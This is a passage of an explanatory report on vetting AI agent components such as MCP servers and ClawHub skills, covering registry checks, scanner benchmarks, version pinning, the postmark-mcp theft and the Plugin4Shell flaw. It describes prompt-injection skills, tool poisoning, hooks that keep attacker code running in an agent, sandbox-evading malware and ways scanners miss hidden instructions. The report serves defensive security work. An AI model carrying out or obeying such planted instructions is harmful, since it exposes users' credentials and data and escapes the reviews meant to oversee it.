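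The compliance firm Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Integrated Components and Dependencies* distinguishes components inside a product from outside systems that the product connects to. Under that interpretation, the due diligence duty applies to a local MCP server shipped with an agent product. A remote server run by another company may instead count as an outside system, but the manufacturer still has to assess and reduce its risks.

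The Act also allows the European Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software, which manufacturers could use as further evidence in their due diligence (Springlex's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) reproduces the provision).

### What a listing proves

Public registries differ in how much they check the components they list, so a reviewer who finds the ticket server in one may be wrong to assume that someone has already checked it.

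The official MCP Registry mainly checks identity. According to the project's documentation on pkg.go.dev, publishers using a GitHub name must log in to that GitHub account or publish through its automated workflows, and publishers using a web domain must prove they control it. The Model Context Protocol documentation says the registry also verifies that the publisher owns the underlying package. These checks stop a stranger from publishing under the help-desk company's domain, but not from registering a similar domain and publishing under that. The security company SafeDep found in *The State of MCP Registries* that look-alike names remained a problem despite the checks.

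Users of the registry "should assume minimal-to-no moderation", according to the Model Context Protocol project's moderation policy. The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they deliberately leave up servers with security vulnerabilities. They rely largely on the registries that store the packages, such as npm, and on other catalogues built from the official one to moderate more closely. When the project launched the registry as a preview, it said that community members would report bad entries and maintainers would then remove them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). People may therefore use a malicious server before anyone has reported it. The registry was still a preview on 3 August 2026, according to QVeris, a vendor that advises users to verify each server's package, publisher and permissions themselves.

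ClawHub, by contrast, relies on its three scanners, and at the time of the ClawHavoc campaign it barely checked who was uploading.

Anthropic and OpenAI review components before listing them in their own directories. Anthropic reviews submissions for safety, security and compatibility, initially and on a continuing basis, and may require developers to fix problems to stay listed. Its checklist for MCP connectors covers how a developer names, describes and divides up tools, and how the server behaves. Developers also agree to maintain their connector's security and respond promptly to problems. Meeting Anthropic's standards doesn't guarantee that a server will be listed.

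OpenAI requires developers to verify their identity, as individuals or businesses, before submitting a plugin. Developers then upload the plugin and connect any remote MCP server through a stable public address. According to xmcp's third-party guide, *How to submit your ChatGPT MCP app*, developers must resolve the findings of automated checks before they submit a draft for review. Manufact, which hosts MCP servers, writes that each tool needs labels showing whether it only reads data, can destroy data or interacts with the outside world, and that reviewers need a working test account if the app has a login.

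| Listing | What it shows | What the retailer still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | The publisher controlled a certain account or domain | Whether that publisher is the right one, and everything about the server's behaviour |
| ClawHub | Scanners produced a verdict on the skill | The publisher, and anything the scanners missed |
| Anthropic's directory | The component passed Anthropic's review | Whether its access suits the retailer's purpose |
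| OpenAI's directory | The publisher verified an identity, and the plugin passed OpenAI's review | Whether its access suits the retailer's purpose |

A platform's review is better evidence than a registry entry, but neither company's policies include figures on how many malicious submissions its reviewers catch. Reviewers who test a remote server through its public address see how it responds during the review, but its operator can change the code afterwards. A platform also can't judge whether a component suits a particular customer. A connector that deletes tickets exactly as described could pass every check and still be wrong for a support agent that only needs to read them.

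Directory review also does not cover private connections. OpenAI tells developers who want a plugin only for themselves or their workspace to connect a custom MCP server instead of submitting the plugin. An organisation has to review such a server itself.

### When staff go round the process

The main objection to approval is that it takes too long. Long delays can defeat the purpose of approval, because an employee who waits three weeks for a ticket server may install one without permission, perhaps on a personal account where the security team cannot see it.

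Employees do use AI without their organisations' knowledge. TechInformed reports that in an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the security company Token Security, 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems and 65% reported agent-related incidents in the previous 12 months. However, the survey covered agents rather than components, and an unknown agent does not prove that someone bypassed a slow approval process. The organisation may have had no approval process or kept poor records. The survey is therefore stronger evidence for keeping an inventory than for the claim that slow approval leads staff to bypass it.

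The usual reply is to make the approved route faster, by matching the amount of review to the risk and by keeping a catalogue of components that anyone may install at once. For example, the retailer could use these tiers:

| Tier | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | The approved ticket server, for the same purpose and with the same access | None beyond confirming the match |
| Low | A writing-style skill for an agent with no credentials, commands or network access | One person reads the instructions |
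| High | A component that runs code near credentials, or an agent that can spend money | The full sequence, with a security specialist |

Reserving full reviews for the requests that need them can save a lot of time. If staff make 40 requests a month and a full review takes four hours, reviewing everything would take 160 hours, roughly one person's full-time job. If 25 of those requests match the catalogue, ten are low-risk and take half an hour each, and five need a full review, the total falls to 25 hours. Simple requests also no longer wait behind complicated ones.

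Tiers fail if reviewers assign them by a component's stated purpose. A hurried reviewer might well have rated ClawHavoc's fake YouTube summarisers low-risk. In the retailer's scheme, the writing-style skill is low-risk because the agent has limited access, but it would move to the high tier on a developer's machine with cloud keys.

A catalogue works best when the host enforces it. If the agent's software loads components only from an internal registry, an employee cannot add an unapproved one by editing a configuration file. Companies can build private registries alongside the official one, according to heise's *MCP Registry launched*. Employees can still use a different agent on a personal laptop, so quick approval still matters.

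No one seems to have published measurements of whether tiers or catalogues reduce unapproved installations. A company can check this itself by recording how long each decision takes and how many unapproved components it finds in regular searches of its machines. If both numbers fall after it introduces a catalogue, the catalogue is probably helping.

A shared catalogue also spreads mistakes, because every team can install a component that one reviewer wrongly approved. Someone must be able to withdraw any entry quickly, including one copied from a public source, and find out which agents use it. According to the Model Context Protocol policy, when maintainers remove a server from the official MCP Registry, they normally mark it as "deleted" but leave its details readable. An internal catalogue that copied the entry earlier will keep offering the server unless it checks for that change.

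## Inspecting a component before approval

A reviewer has to inspect the ticket server's files to learn what they do, because the server's publisher and permissions reveal little about their behavior. There are four main inspection methods, and each misses problems, some of which another can catch.

| Method | What it examines | What it produces | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware reputation | Files, web addresses and domains | A count of the services that detected a known threat | New malware, misleading instructions, excessive permissions |
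| Static code rules | Code and text, without running them | A list of matches, with the rule and location of each | Whether a match serves an honest purpose, and anything downloaded later |
| Language-model review | Instructions, declared permissions and sometimes code | Written warnings with a score or severity | Behaviour at run time, and any files left out of the review |
| Sandbox execution | The component while it runs | A record of files opened, programs started and network connections made | Behaviour that the test does not trigger |

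### Malware reputation

A reputation service checks a component's files and links against threats that security companies have already identified. According to Koc and colleagues, Google's VirusTotal sends the files and links to about 70 antivirus engines and web-reputation services and reports how many detected a threat.

A match in a malware database is strong evidence against a component, but finding no match is much weaker evidence that the component is safe, because databases lag behind new malware. The service also doesn't check permissions, so a ticket server that requires a key to the whole payment account could still pass.

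### Static code rules

Static analysis searches files for suspicious patterns without running them. A rule might match code that opens a file of cloud keys, or a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. Each finding lists the rule and the matching line, so the reviewer can go straight to it. On ClawHub in May 2026, the most common findings were commands run in risky ways (1,428 skills), credentials read from the environment (1,298) and secrets written into the files (1,219).

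Benign components often match the same rules. The retailer's ticket server has to read a key from its environment and send it over the network, and a credential-stealing program does the same. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 530 patterns on 1,650 skills. The patterns matched 135 of the 150 malicious skills, but also 406 of the 1,500 benign ones, a false alarm rate of 27.1%.

A clean result can also mean that the tool couldn't read the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. The static analyser flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because its parser couldn't handle JavaScript properly.

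Some scanners for MCP servers check only the list of tools that the server advertises, not the code. They can catch a poisoned description but not a tool that behaves differently from its description. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compared one such scanner with detectors trained on records of agent sessions and concluded that the scanner could not replace them.

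### Language-model review

A language model can read a component's instructions, infer its purpose and compare that purpose with the access it requests. If the retailer's refund skill requested SSH keys, a model could flag the request because refunds don't need them, even if no rule mentioned refunds. ClawHub uses such a tool, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which warns about problems such as excessive permissions and tool poisoning.

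A component can trigger a warning without being malicious. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer through the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, which reflected how much access users were granting, but ClawHub's verdict was "clean" because the skill openly explains what it does.

The reviewing model also reads text that an attacker may have written, which can mislead it. Its answers can also vary between runs. In three runs over the same 1,500 benign skills, SkillGate's model raised 7, 24 and 20 false alarms, and it flagged only about seven skills in all three. Attackers can also hide instructions in files that a scanner doesn't examine. In *MMSkillRisk* (2026), the harmful instructions were in images, and none of five scanners flagged more than 11.1% of the compromised packages.

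Reading every file with a model is slow and expensive, so many tools apply static rules first and send only suspicious material to the model. SkillGate sends short excerpts around each match. This cut its false alarm rate from 27.1% to 1.13%, but the share of malicious skills it caught also fell, from 90% to 76.9%. Screening averaged about 0.8 seconds per file. All the malicious skills in the test were handmade, so the result may not carry over to real attacks.

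Filtering with rules first is risky because a skill the rules miss never reaches the model. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) examined two scanners that work this way and found that they had labelled as safe more than 97% of the cases they missed. The scanner proposed in that paper avoids this problem because its early checks can flag skills as suspicious but cannot clear them.

### Execution in a sandbox

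A sandbox is an isolated environment where a reviewer can run a component without endangering real systems. Monitoring tools record the component's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network address. The retailer could run the ticket server in a sandbox with a fake payment token in a nearby file, ask it to fetch a few invented tickets, and see whether it opens that file or connects to anything other than the help desk.

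A record of system calls can contradict the agent's own log. In an example from *AgentSpy* (2026), the log shows a single successful tool call, but the system calls show a program opening the user's private SSH key and then connecting to an outside address. AgentSpy checks such records against fixed rules, one of which forbids the agent from opening a private key in the SSH folder. A sandbox that protects users in daily work would block the forbidden action, so any steps that depend on it would never happen. A reviewer learns more by letting the whole sequence run in isolation.

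Sandbox execution flagged all nine vulnerable MCP servers in the test, including the seven written in JavaScript. The test included no benign servers, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate.

The main limitation of sandbox testing is coverage. A test that never ran a search would have missed the backdoors that Koi found in ClawHub's search skills. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that some malware detects the sandbox and runs harmlessly, or tries to break out of it. Getting the component to run can also be hard. According to *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), many MCP-related repositories contain examples, libraries or half-finished integrations that are not easy for a scanner to start automatically.

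A reviewer of a remote server can observe only its responses. Any component can also behave differently after the test, as researchers showed with a harmless skill that passed scanners and then changed.

Sandbox runs are especially useful for confirming what other methods suggest. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes a system in which a language model searches MCP servers for vulnerabilities and sketches how someone might exploit them. In the paper, a finding counts as confirmed only after a person reproduces its effect in a sandbox.

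### How often ClawHub's scanners agree

An organisation could choose the cheapest method if they all found the same problems. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing results from VirusTotal, a static analyser and SkillSpector for the latest public versions of 67,453 skills. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious.

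| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.2% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.3% |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.7% |
| Static analysis only | 805 | 1.2% |
| SkillSpector and static analysis | 3,043 | 4.5% |
| SkillSpector and VirusTotal | 2,818 | 4.2% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 118 | 0.2% |
| All three | 468 | 0.69% |

Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. SkillSpector, which flagged nearly half the registry, produced 91% of those single flags. But the other two scanners rarely agreed either. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills and the static analyser flagged 4,434, with only 586 in common. If each had flagged the same number at random, they would have had about 343 in common.

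ClawHub then uses a language model to rate each skill clean, suspicious or malicious, based on the three results and the skill's origin and moderation history. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it.

| Verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
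| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

VirusTotal flagged most of the skills judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged most of those judged suspicious. Koc and colleagues attribute this split to what each scanner examines. Antivirus engines look for malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent too much authority or don't explain what they do. One suspicious skill, a remote control for Roku televisions, came from a known OpenClaw maintainer and seemed honest, but it allowed commands through Telegram, a messaging app, without properly explaining this or clearly controlling who could send them.

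Some kinds of warning are better signs of a suspicious skill than others. SkillSpector warned about data leaving the machine in 1,196 clean skills and 996 suspicious ones, since legitimate skills such as email summarisers also need to send data out. Warnings about dangerous code execution were much more common among suspicious skills, with 1,327 cases compared with 302 among clean ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of these verdicts with access to the scanners' results, and none of the verdicts is human ground truth. A scanner's agreement with a verdict therefore doesn't show that the scanner was right. The "malicious" verdict also covers more than malware. One skill received it for promoting ways to get past CAPTCHAs and other bot detection. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which is responsible for the registry, and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. Their data are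 good evidence that the scanners disagree, but finding out which scanners are accurate requires testing them on skills already known to be malicious or safe.

### Testing detectors on known malicious skills

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones for *MalSkillBench*. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. They generated the other 3,214 by having a language model, with its safety refusals removed, insert known attack patterns into copies of ordinary skills.

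The generated skills cover 108 combinations of attack type, harmful behaviour and hiding place. There are three attack types:

- **Code injection** puts the attack in a script or a block of code.
- **Prompt injection** puts it in the written instructions.
- **Mixed attacks** divide it, for example by having the instructions download a file that a script then runs.

To verify each generated skill, the team had a coding agent use it in a sandbox for up to six minutes while monitoring tools recorded system calls. The skill passed if the record matched at least one of its intended harmful behaviours, or if a second language model judged with at least 70% confidence that such a behaviour had occurred. After a failure, the generator received an explanation and could try again up to three times. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Two researchers then checked 300 of those that passed and agreed that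 all were malicious and correctly labelled.

Verification is weaker for prompt injection. Instructions that change only what an agent says leave no trace in the system calls, so verifying those samples depends on the second model's judgement. The team also accepted a prompt-injection skill if the agent recognised the attack and refused it, which shows that the attack is recognisable but not that it works.

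The benign skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub, and all had passed the registry's screening. Guo and colleagues chose popular skills because false alarms about them would affect the most people.

#### The real samples

The 703 real skills are much less varied than the generated ones. Two accounts uploaded 81% of them, and 86.3% relied on a fake prerequisite, the method used in the ClawHavoc campaign. Only 12 tried to take control of the agent itself. In one of these, a setup script added a session-start hook to the agent's settings, so the attacker's code kept running even if the user never opened the skill again. In another, a script rewrote the agent's statement of its own purpose.

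#### Results for 12 detectors

In the table below, recall is the share of malicious skills that a detector flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign skills it flagged.

| Detector | Method | Recall | False alarms among 4,000 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
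| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 1,215 | 30.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static | Rules | 35.6% | 384 | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 | 2.05% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, static | Rules | 28.7% | 548 | 13.7% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |
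| Panguard Skill Auditor | Rules | 18.6% | 229 | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 244 | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 858 | 21.5% |

No detector combined high recall with few false alarms. The most sensitive ones flagged legitimate skills that install helper programs, run commands or request tokens, because malicious skills do these things too. The most conservative ones flagged a skill only when it contained an unmistakable sign of malice, and most malicious skills don't contain one.

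Guo and colleagues also report recall by attack type. The figures fit the overall totals only if they cover the generated skills alone.

| Detector | Code injection | Prompt injection | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Cisco, with model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco, static | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

Sentry's full scanner caught 97.6% of prompt-injection attacks and more than 91% of cases of every harmful behaviour. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection. The description fits the other detectors better. When a skill aimed to put biased or false content into the agent's answers, AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of cases and Cisco's scanner with a model caught 32.1%. Even these figures may be too high, because both scanners ran on GPT-5.4-mini,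 which also helped decide which prompt-injection samples to include.

Guo and colleagues also tried 11 tools built to scan ordinary software packages or detect prompt injection. Several caught nearly every malicious skill, but only by flagging almost everything, and one flagged all 4,000 benign skills. Combining tools didn't solve the problem. When an alarm from either tool was enough, some pairs reached 100% recall but also flagged nearly every benign skill. When both tools had to agree, some pairs raised no false alarms but caught at most 5% of malicious skills.

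#### Why real samples change the ranking

When tested on only the 703 real skills, VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9% and Snyk's from 28.7% to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 86.6% to 74.0%.

VirusTotal did well on the benchmark's real skills mainly because 609 of them deliver malware, mostly as part of a few large campaigns. It caught 99.3% of those, but only 3 of the 33 real skills that stole credentials directly. The search for real samples also started from public reports, so antivirus companies had presumably had time to add the samples to their databases. In the rest of the benchmark, VirusTotal caught only about 7% of malicious skills.

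Guo and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they say that testing only on real samples moves VirusTotal to the top of the field. Cisco's scanner with a model caught 98.2% of the real skills, and the breakdown by behaviour implies that Sentry's full scanner caught at least 92%. A buyer who saw only these results could still conclude that an antivirus service was enough.

The real samples show what a few attackers did in early 2026, and the generated ones give rare attacks about as much weight as common ones, so neither ranking predicts how a detector will perform next year. The real samples are more useful to a reviewer who wants to stop repeats of known campaigns, while the full benchmark is more useful for judging how a detector might perform when attackers change their methods.

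### Detectors that combine code and text

Some attacks look harmless until someone reads the code and instructions together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint files. Its instructions tell the agent to run a backup script after each edit, and the script uploads the presentation to a stranger's server. A reviewer who read only the instructions or only the code could miss the attack, because backups are routine and many legitimate scripts upload files.

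Three newer detectors try to make this connection in different ways.

**MalSkills**, by Wang and colleagues, first uses 2,665 rules and a language model to find sensitive operations in a skill's code, instructions and settings. It then builds a graph of the data each operation uses and where that data goes next. For example, the graph might link a setting that copies cloud keys into a "diagnostic bundle" to a script that uploads the bundle. Finally, it uses known attack patterns and a language model to determine whether the linked operations amount to an attack.

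**SCS**, the detector from Zhao and colleagues, gives the language model a smaller role. The model translates each written instruction into simple operations, such as "read this file" or "send this data", and SCS adds them to a graph of the skill's code. Fixed rules then track whether each piece of data is sensitive and where it came from. If a sensitive file reaches an operation that sends data out, a rule raises an alarm. In a test on 400 sample instructions, five models translated 92.5–94.5% correctly.

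**SkillLite**, by Ou and colleagues, is for organisations that don't want to send private code to an outside AI company, so it works with small models that can run on a single graphics card. Ordinary analysers collect suspicious behaviour from the whole package. The model then works out the skill's purpose and judges whether that purpose explains what the analysers found. Removing the step that infers the purpose reduced recall on one benchmark from 96.1% to 29.2%.

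The false alarm rates for the 234-skill tests below follow from the accuracy and recall that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Detector | Test data | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 200 skills chosen by its authors | 92% | 5% |
| MalSkills, retested by Zhao and colleagues | 234 skills | 93.7% | 60% |
| SCS | The same 234 skills, chosen by its authors | 95.2% | 24% |
| SkillLite | MalSkillBench | 86.9% | 5.1% |
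| SkillLite | SkillTrustBench | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| SkillLite | MaliciousAgentSkillsBench, real skills only | 73.7% | 4.8% |

MalSkills shows why outside tests matter. When Zhao and colleagues retested it, its recall held up, which is not surprising because they drew many of their malicious skills from its original dataset. But it flagged 60% of the benign skills, compared with 5% in Wang and colleagues' own tests. The retest took some of its benign skills from elsewhere and did not use the language model behind the 5% figure. The choice of model matters, but the false alarm rate in Wang and colleagues' tests ranged only from 5% to 24% across models.

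SCS's controlled results come only from its own dataset, although most of the malicious skills in it came from earlier collections. On that dataset, its advantage over AI-Infra-Guard depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, SCS scored 89.0% and AI-Infra-Guard 88.7% on F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, SCS scored 86.2% and AI-Infra-Guard 67.0%. This suggests that SCS's fixed rules make it less dependent on a good model.

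SkillLite has the broadest evidence of the three, but that evidence isn't fully independent, because one SkillLite author also worked on MalSkillBench and another on MaliciousAgentSkillsBench. For SkillTrustBench, the team left out 1,014 samples labelled suspicious, which were probably the hardest to classify. SkillLite missed more than a quarter of the real malicious skills in MaliciousAgentSkillsBench, and Ou and colleagues say that many of the missed skills behaved in ways that seemed to fit their stated purpose. SkillLite beat the other scanners partly because most of them had to run on the same small model, so the results don't show how it compares with them at their best.

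*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) presents a newer detector that combines static analysis, sandbox runs and an agent that investigates skills. Its comparison leaves out both MalSkills and the scanner from *Scan Before You Install*, so it doesn't show which approach is best.

### Why most alarms can be false

Unlike registries, benchmarks contain roughly equal numbers of malicious and benign skills. Suppose a registry receives 10,000 skills and 30 of them are malicious. That is 0.3%, the share that received a malicious verdict in *ClawHub Security Signals*. Suppose also that detectors perform as well on these 10,000 skills as they did on MalSkillBench.

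Cisco's scanner with a language model has a recall of 92.7%, so it catches about 28 of the 30 malicious skills. It also flags 36.6% of the 9,970 benign ones, or about 3,650 skills, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. Snyk's scanner flags only 2.05% of the benign skills, or about 204, but its recall is 28.7%, so it catches only about 9 malicious skills.

| Detector | Caught, out of 30 | False alarms | Correct alarms | Malicious skills among those not flagged |
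|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with model | 28 | 3,650 | 0.8% | 1 in 2,900 |
| Snyk | 9 | 204 | 4% | 1 in 460 |
| SkillLite | 26 | 508 | 5% | 1 in 2,400 |

If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking Cisco's alarms would take more than 600 hours and Snyk's about 36. The last column shows how informative a clean result is. Before any scan, one skill in 333 is malicious. Among the skills Snyk clears, one in 460 still is, so a clean result from Snyk should reassure a reviewer very little.

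If only 15 skills were malicious, the share of correct alarms would fall by about half. The share also depends on how detectable malicious skills are, and real ones may be easier or harder to detect than those in the benchmark, as VirusTotal's results show.

The false alarm rates may be too high because they come from popular skills, which may do more than typical ones and therefore look riskier. Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. At the 5% false alarm rate from their own test, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms, but it flagged only 620 skills, and reviewers confirmed that 400 of them were malicious. SCS flagged 2,473 of 66,157 ClawHub skills, and Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 of those with sandbox runs and manual review. That leaves about three unconfirmed alarms for every confirmed one, though still far fewer than its 24% false alarm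 rate would suggest. Neither scan shows how many malicious skills the detector missed.

A registry that automatically blocked everything Cisco's scanner flagged could reject more than a third of its honest publishers. Automatic blocking makes more sense for matches with known malware. VirusTotal raised only 4 false alarms in MalSkillBench, but this probably understates its false alarm rate because the benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal. Across all of ClawHub, VirusTotal rated 4.4% of the skills with a clean verdict as suspicious or malicious. A registry could therefore block confirmed malware immediately and hold weaker matches for human review.

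The retailer can use a more sensitive scanner than a public registry can, because it has fewer components to review. If its staff request 40 components a month, a scanner with a 36.6% false alarm rate would flag about 15 harmless ones. A reviewer can read 15 reports, check whether each component's purpose explains the warning, and run any doubtful components in a sandbox.

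## Keeping the installed version the same as the approved one

Suppose the retailer's reviewer approves version 2.1 of the ticket server on Monday, and the publisher releases version 2.2 on Thursday. If the host is configured to use the newest version, the agent may run 2.2 the next time it starts, although nobody at the retailer has read the new code. The approval covers only the files the reviewer inspected and how those files behaved during one test.

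A post-approval change, often called a rug pull, is a change in a component's behaviour after it has been reviewed. Many such changes are ordinary updates. However, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that a server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without another approval, and that users often don't learn of the change.

The main defence is pinning, which fixes an installation to one exact version, usually identified by a cryptographic hash. How much pinning helps depends on where the change happens.

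### Three kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Does pinning the component stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The component's own files, in a new release | A new version of the ticket server | Yes, if the host checks that it received the pinned version |
| Content behind a link that the component fetches | A setup page that a skill tells the agent to follow | No, unless the organisation keeps and pins its own copy of the page |
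| The behaviour of a remote server | The payment company's server | No, although pinning its tool descriptions reveals changes to that text |

The retailer never receives the remote payment server's code, so it can pin only the server's web address. That fixes where the agent connects but not what the server does. Red Hat points out that an operator can change what a remote server returns without a commit (a recorded code change) in the plugin's repository, so the change doesn't trigger the reviews or automated tests that a commit would.

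A component can also change its behaviour while its files stay the same. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server gave a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. A program can contain a switch like this from the start without its hash ever changing, so pinning the approved version also preserves anything the reviewer missed.

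### A new release: postmark-mcp

In September 2025, a developer copied the code of the official MCP server for Postmark, an email delivery service, and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". Early versions sent emails correctly. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident.

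The package's 15 good versions were poor evidence of a track record because they came out in about two days. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. Koi, which discovered the theft, nevertheless described the package as a trusted part of developers' daily work after those 15 versions.

Koi's estimate of the damage is also uncertain. It reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and concluded that about 300 organisations were sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News reported only 1,643 downloads in total. That total covers every version, and one organisation can download a package many times, so Koi's estimate of 300 organisations could be far too high.

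A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious line automatically. Pinning would also have made the next review easier. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* identifies the blind copy as the only notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. A reviewer comparing the two would have had one suspicious line to read, instead of having to spot it on line 231 while rereading the whole program.

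The comparison has to use the package that npm delivers. Postmark's official repository didn't contain the extra line, so a reviewer who looked there would have found nothing wrong. A server's self-reported version number is also unreliable, since the malicious 1.0.18 code that Snyk published still reported version 1.0.0 to clients.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but installed copies kept running. A pin can likewise keep a bad version in place until someone removes it. Victims also had to replace any credentials they had sent by email.

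The cloned skills that Zenity Labs reported in August 2026 also turned malicious only later. Pinning would have kept early users on a harmless copy, but anyone who first installed a skill after the change would have pinned the malicious version.

### What tags, hashes, signatures and provenance prove

A pin identifies the approved version only as precisely as the label it uses. Signatures and provenance records add evidence about where that version came from.

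| Evidence | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Version tag, such as v2.1 | Someone with control of the project gave these files this label | That the label pointed to the same files last week |
| Commit hash | Which snapshot of the source code someone selected | That the installed package came from that snapshot |
| Content hash | The files match the approved files exactly | That the approved files are safe |
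| Signature | Someone with a particular private key signed the files | That the signer is honest, or that nobody stole the key |
| Provenance record | Which source code and build process produced the package | That no attacker controlled either of them |

In Git, the system most software projects use to record changes, a project's owner can move a version tag such as v2.1 to different code at any time. The name of a branch, or line of development, is even less stable because it normally moves with every change. Red Hat gives the example of an automated build that refers to a third-party action by its main branch, and so runs whatever code is there at the time.

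A hash is a short string that a program calculates from data, and it changes completely if even one character of the data changes. A Git commit hash has 40 characters and identifies a snapshot of a project's source code. It doesn't identify the contents of an npm package that the publisher built separately, so a reviewer who checked only Postmark's repository would not have verified the postmark-mcp package on npm.

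A content hash avoids this problem because the retailer calculates it from the package itself. When the host downloads the ticket server, it calculates the hash again and refuses to install the package if the two hashes differ. This check could have caught the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace.

The pin also has to cover dependencies. If the retailer pins the ticket server but lets it load the newest versions of the four packages it depends on, the publisher of any of those packages can change what runs on the machine. Package managers can record exact versions and content hashes for the whole set in a lock file.

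The publisher signs a hash of the package with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature to detect whether a stranger altered the package on its way to the user. A provenance record is a signed statement from the system that built the package, naming the repository, the commit and the build process. An accurate record for the fake postmark-mcp could not have named Postmark's repository as its source, so a host that required that source would have rejected the package.

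Docker pins each MCP server it builds for its catalogue to a specific Git commit, which helps users trace the server back to its source code. It also has AI agents review incoming changes. The Agent Plugins 1.0.0 format, by contrast, has no signature checks, so an organisation that wants them has to add them through its own registry or tools.

### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

A pin works only if the software that installs the component enforces it. On 17 September 2026, the security firm AIR published *Plugin4Shell*, which describes a flaw in Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. According to AIR, these coding agents requested the commit that a marketplace had pinned but never checked that they had received it.

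Git can interpret a name in more than one way. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit this so that a request for the approved commit returned different code. The agent would install that code and still report that it had installed the approved commit. This could happen even if the marketplace reviewed the plugin carefully and pinned the correct commit, and the user would see nothing unusual.

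*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix. After fetching the plugin, the agent has to check which commit is in the folder and stop if it doesn't match the pin. AIR argues that marketplaces can't fully solve the problem because the check has to happen inside the agent. Accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub would block one version of the attack, but not the one that affects Gemini CLI.

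AIR disclosed the flaw to all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September and published the results on 6 October:

| Agent | Reported status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
| OpenAI Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The public changelog lists the check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
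| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Digital Matters found no changelog entry for the check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it had deprecated the product |

GitHub's documentation describes a pinned Copilot plugin as protected against changes to branches, so customers could reasonably have relied on a guarantee that the software did not provide. Google moved Gemini CLI's consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June, so anyone still using Gemini CLI can't count on a patch.

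The attacker must control the plugin's repository, either as its author, through a stolen account or by taking over a project that has changed hands. AIR reports takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills already in use and says they affected 134,000 agents. It also claims that Plugin4Shell left "millions of agents" vulnerable. All of these figures are AIR's own. The company sells a managed marketplace and says its customers were not affected.

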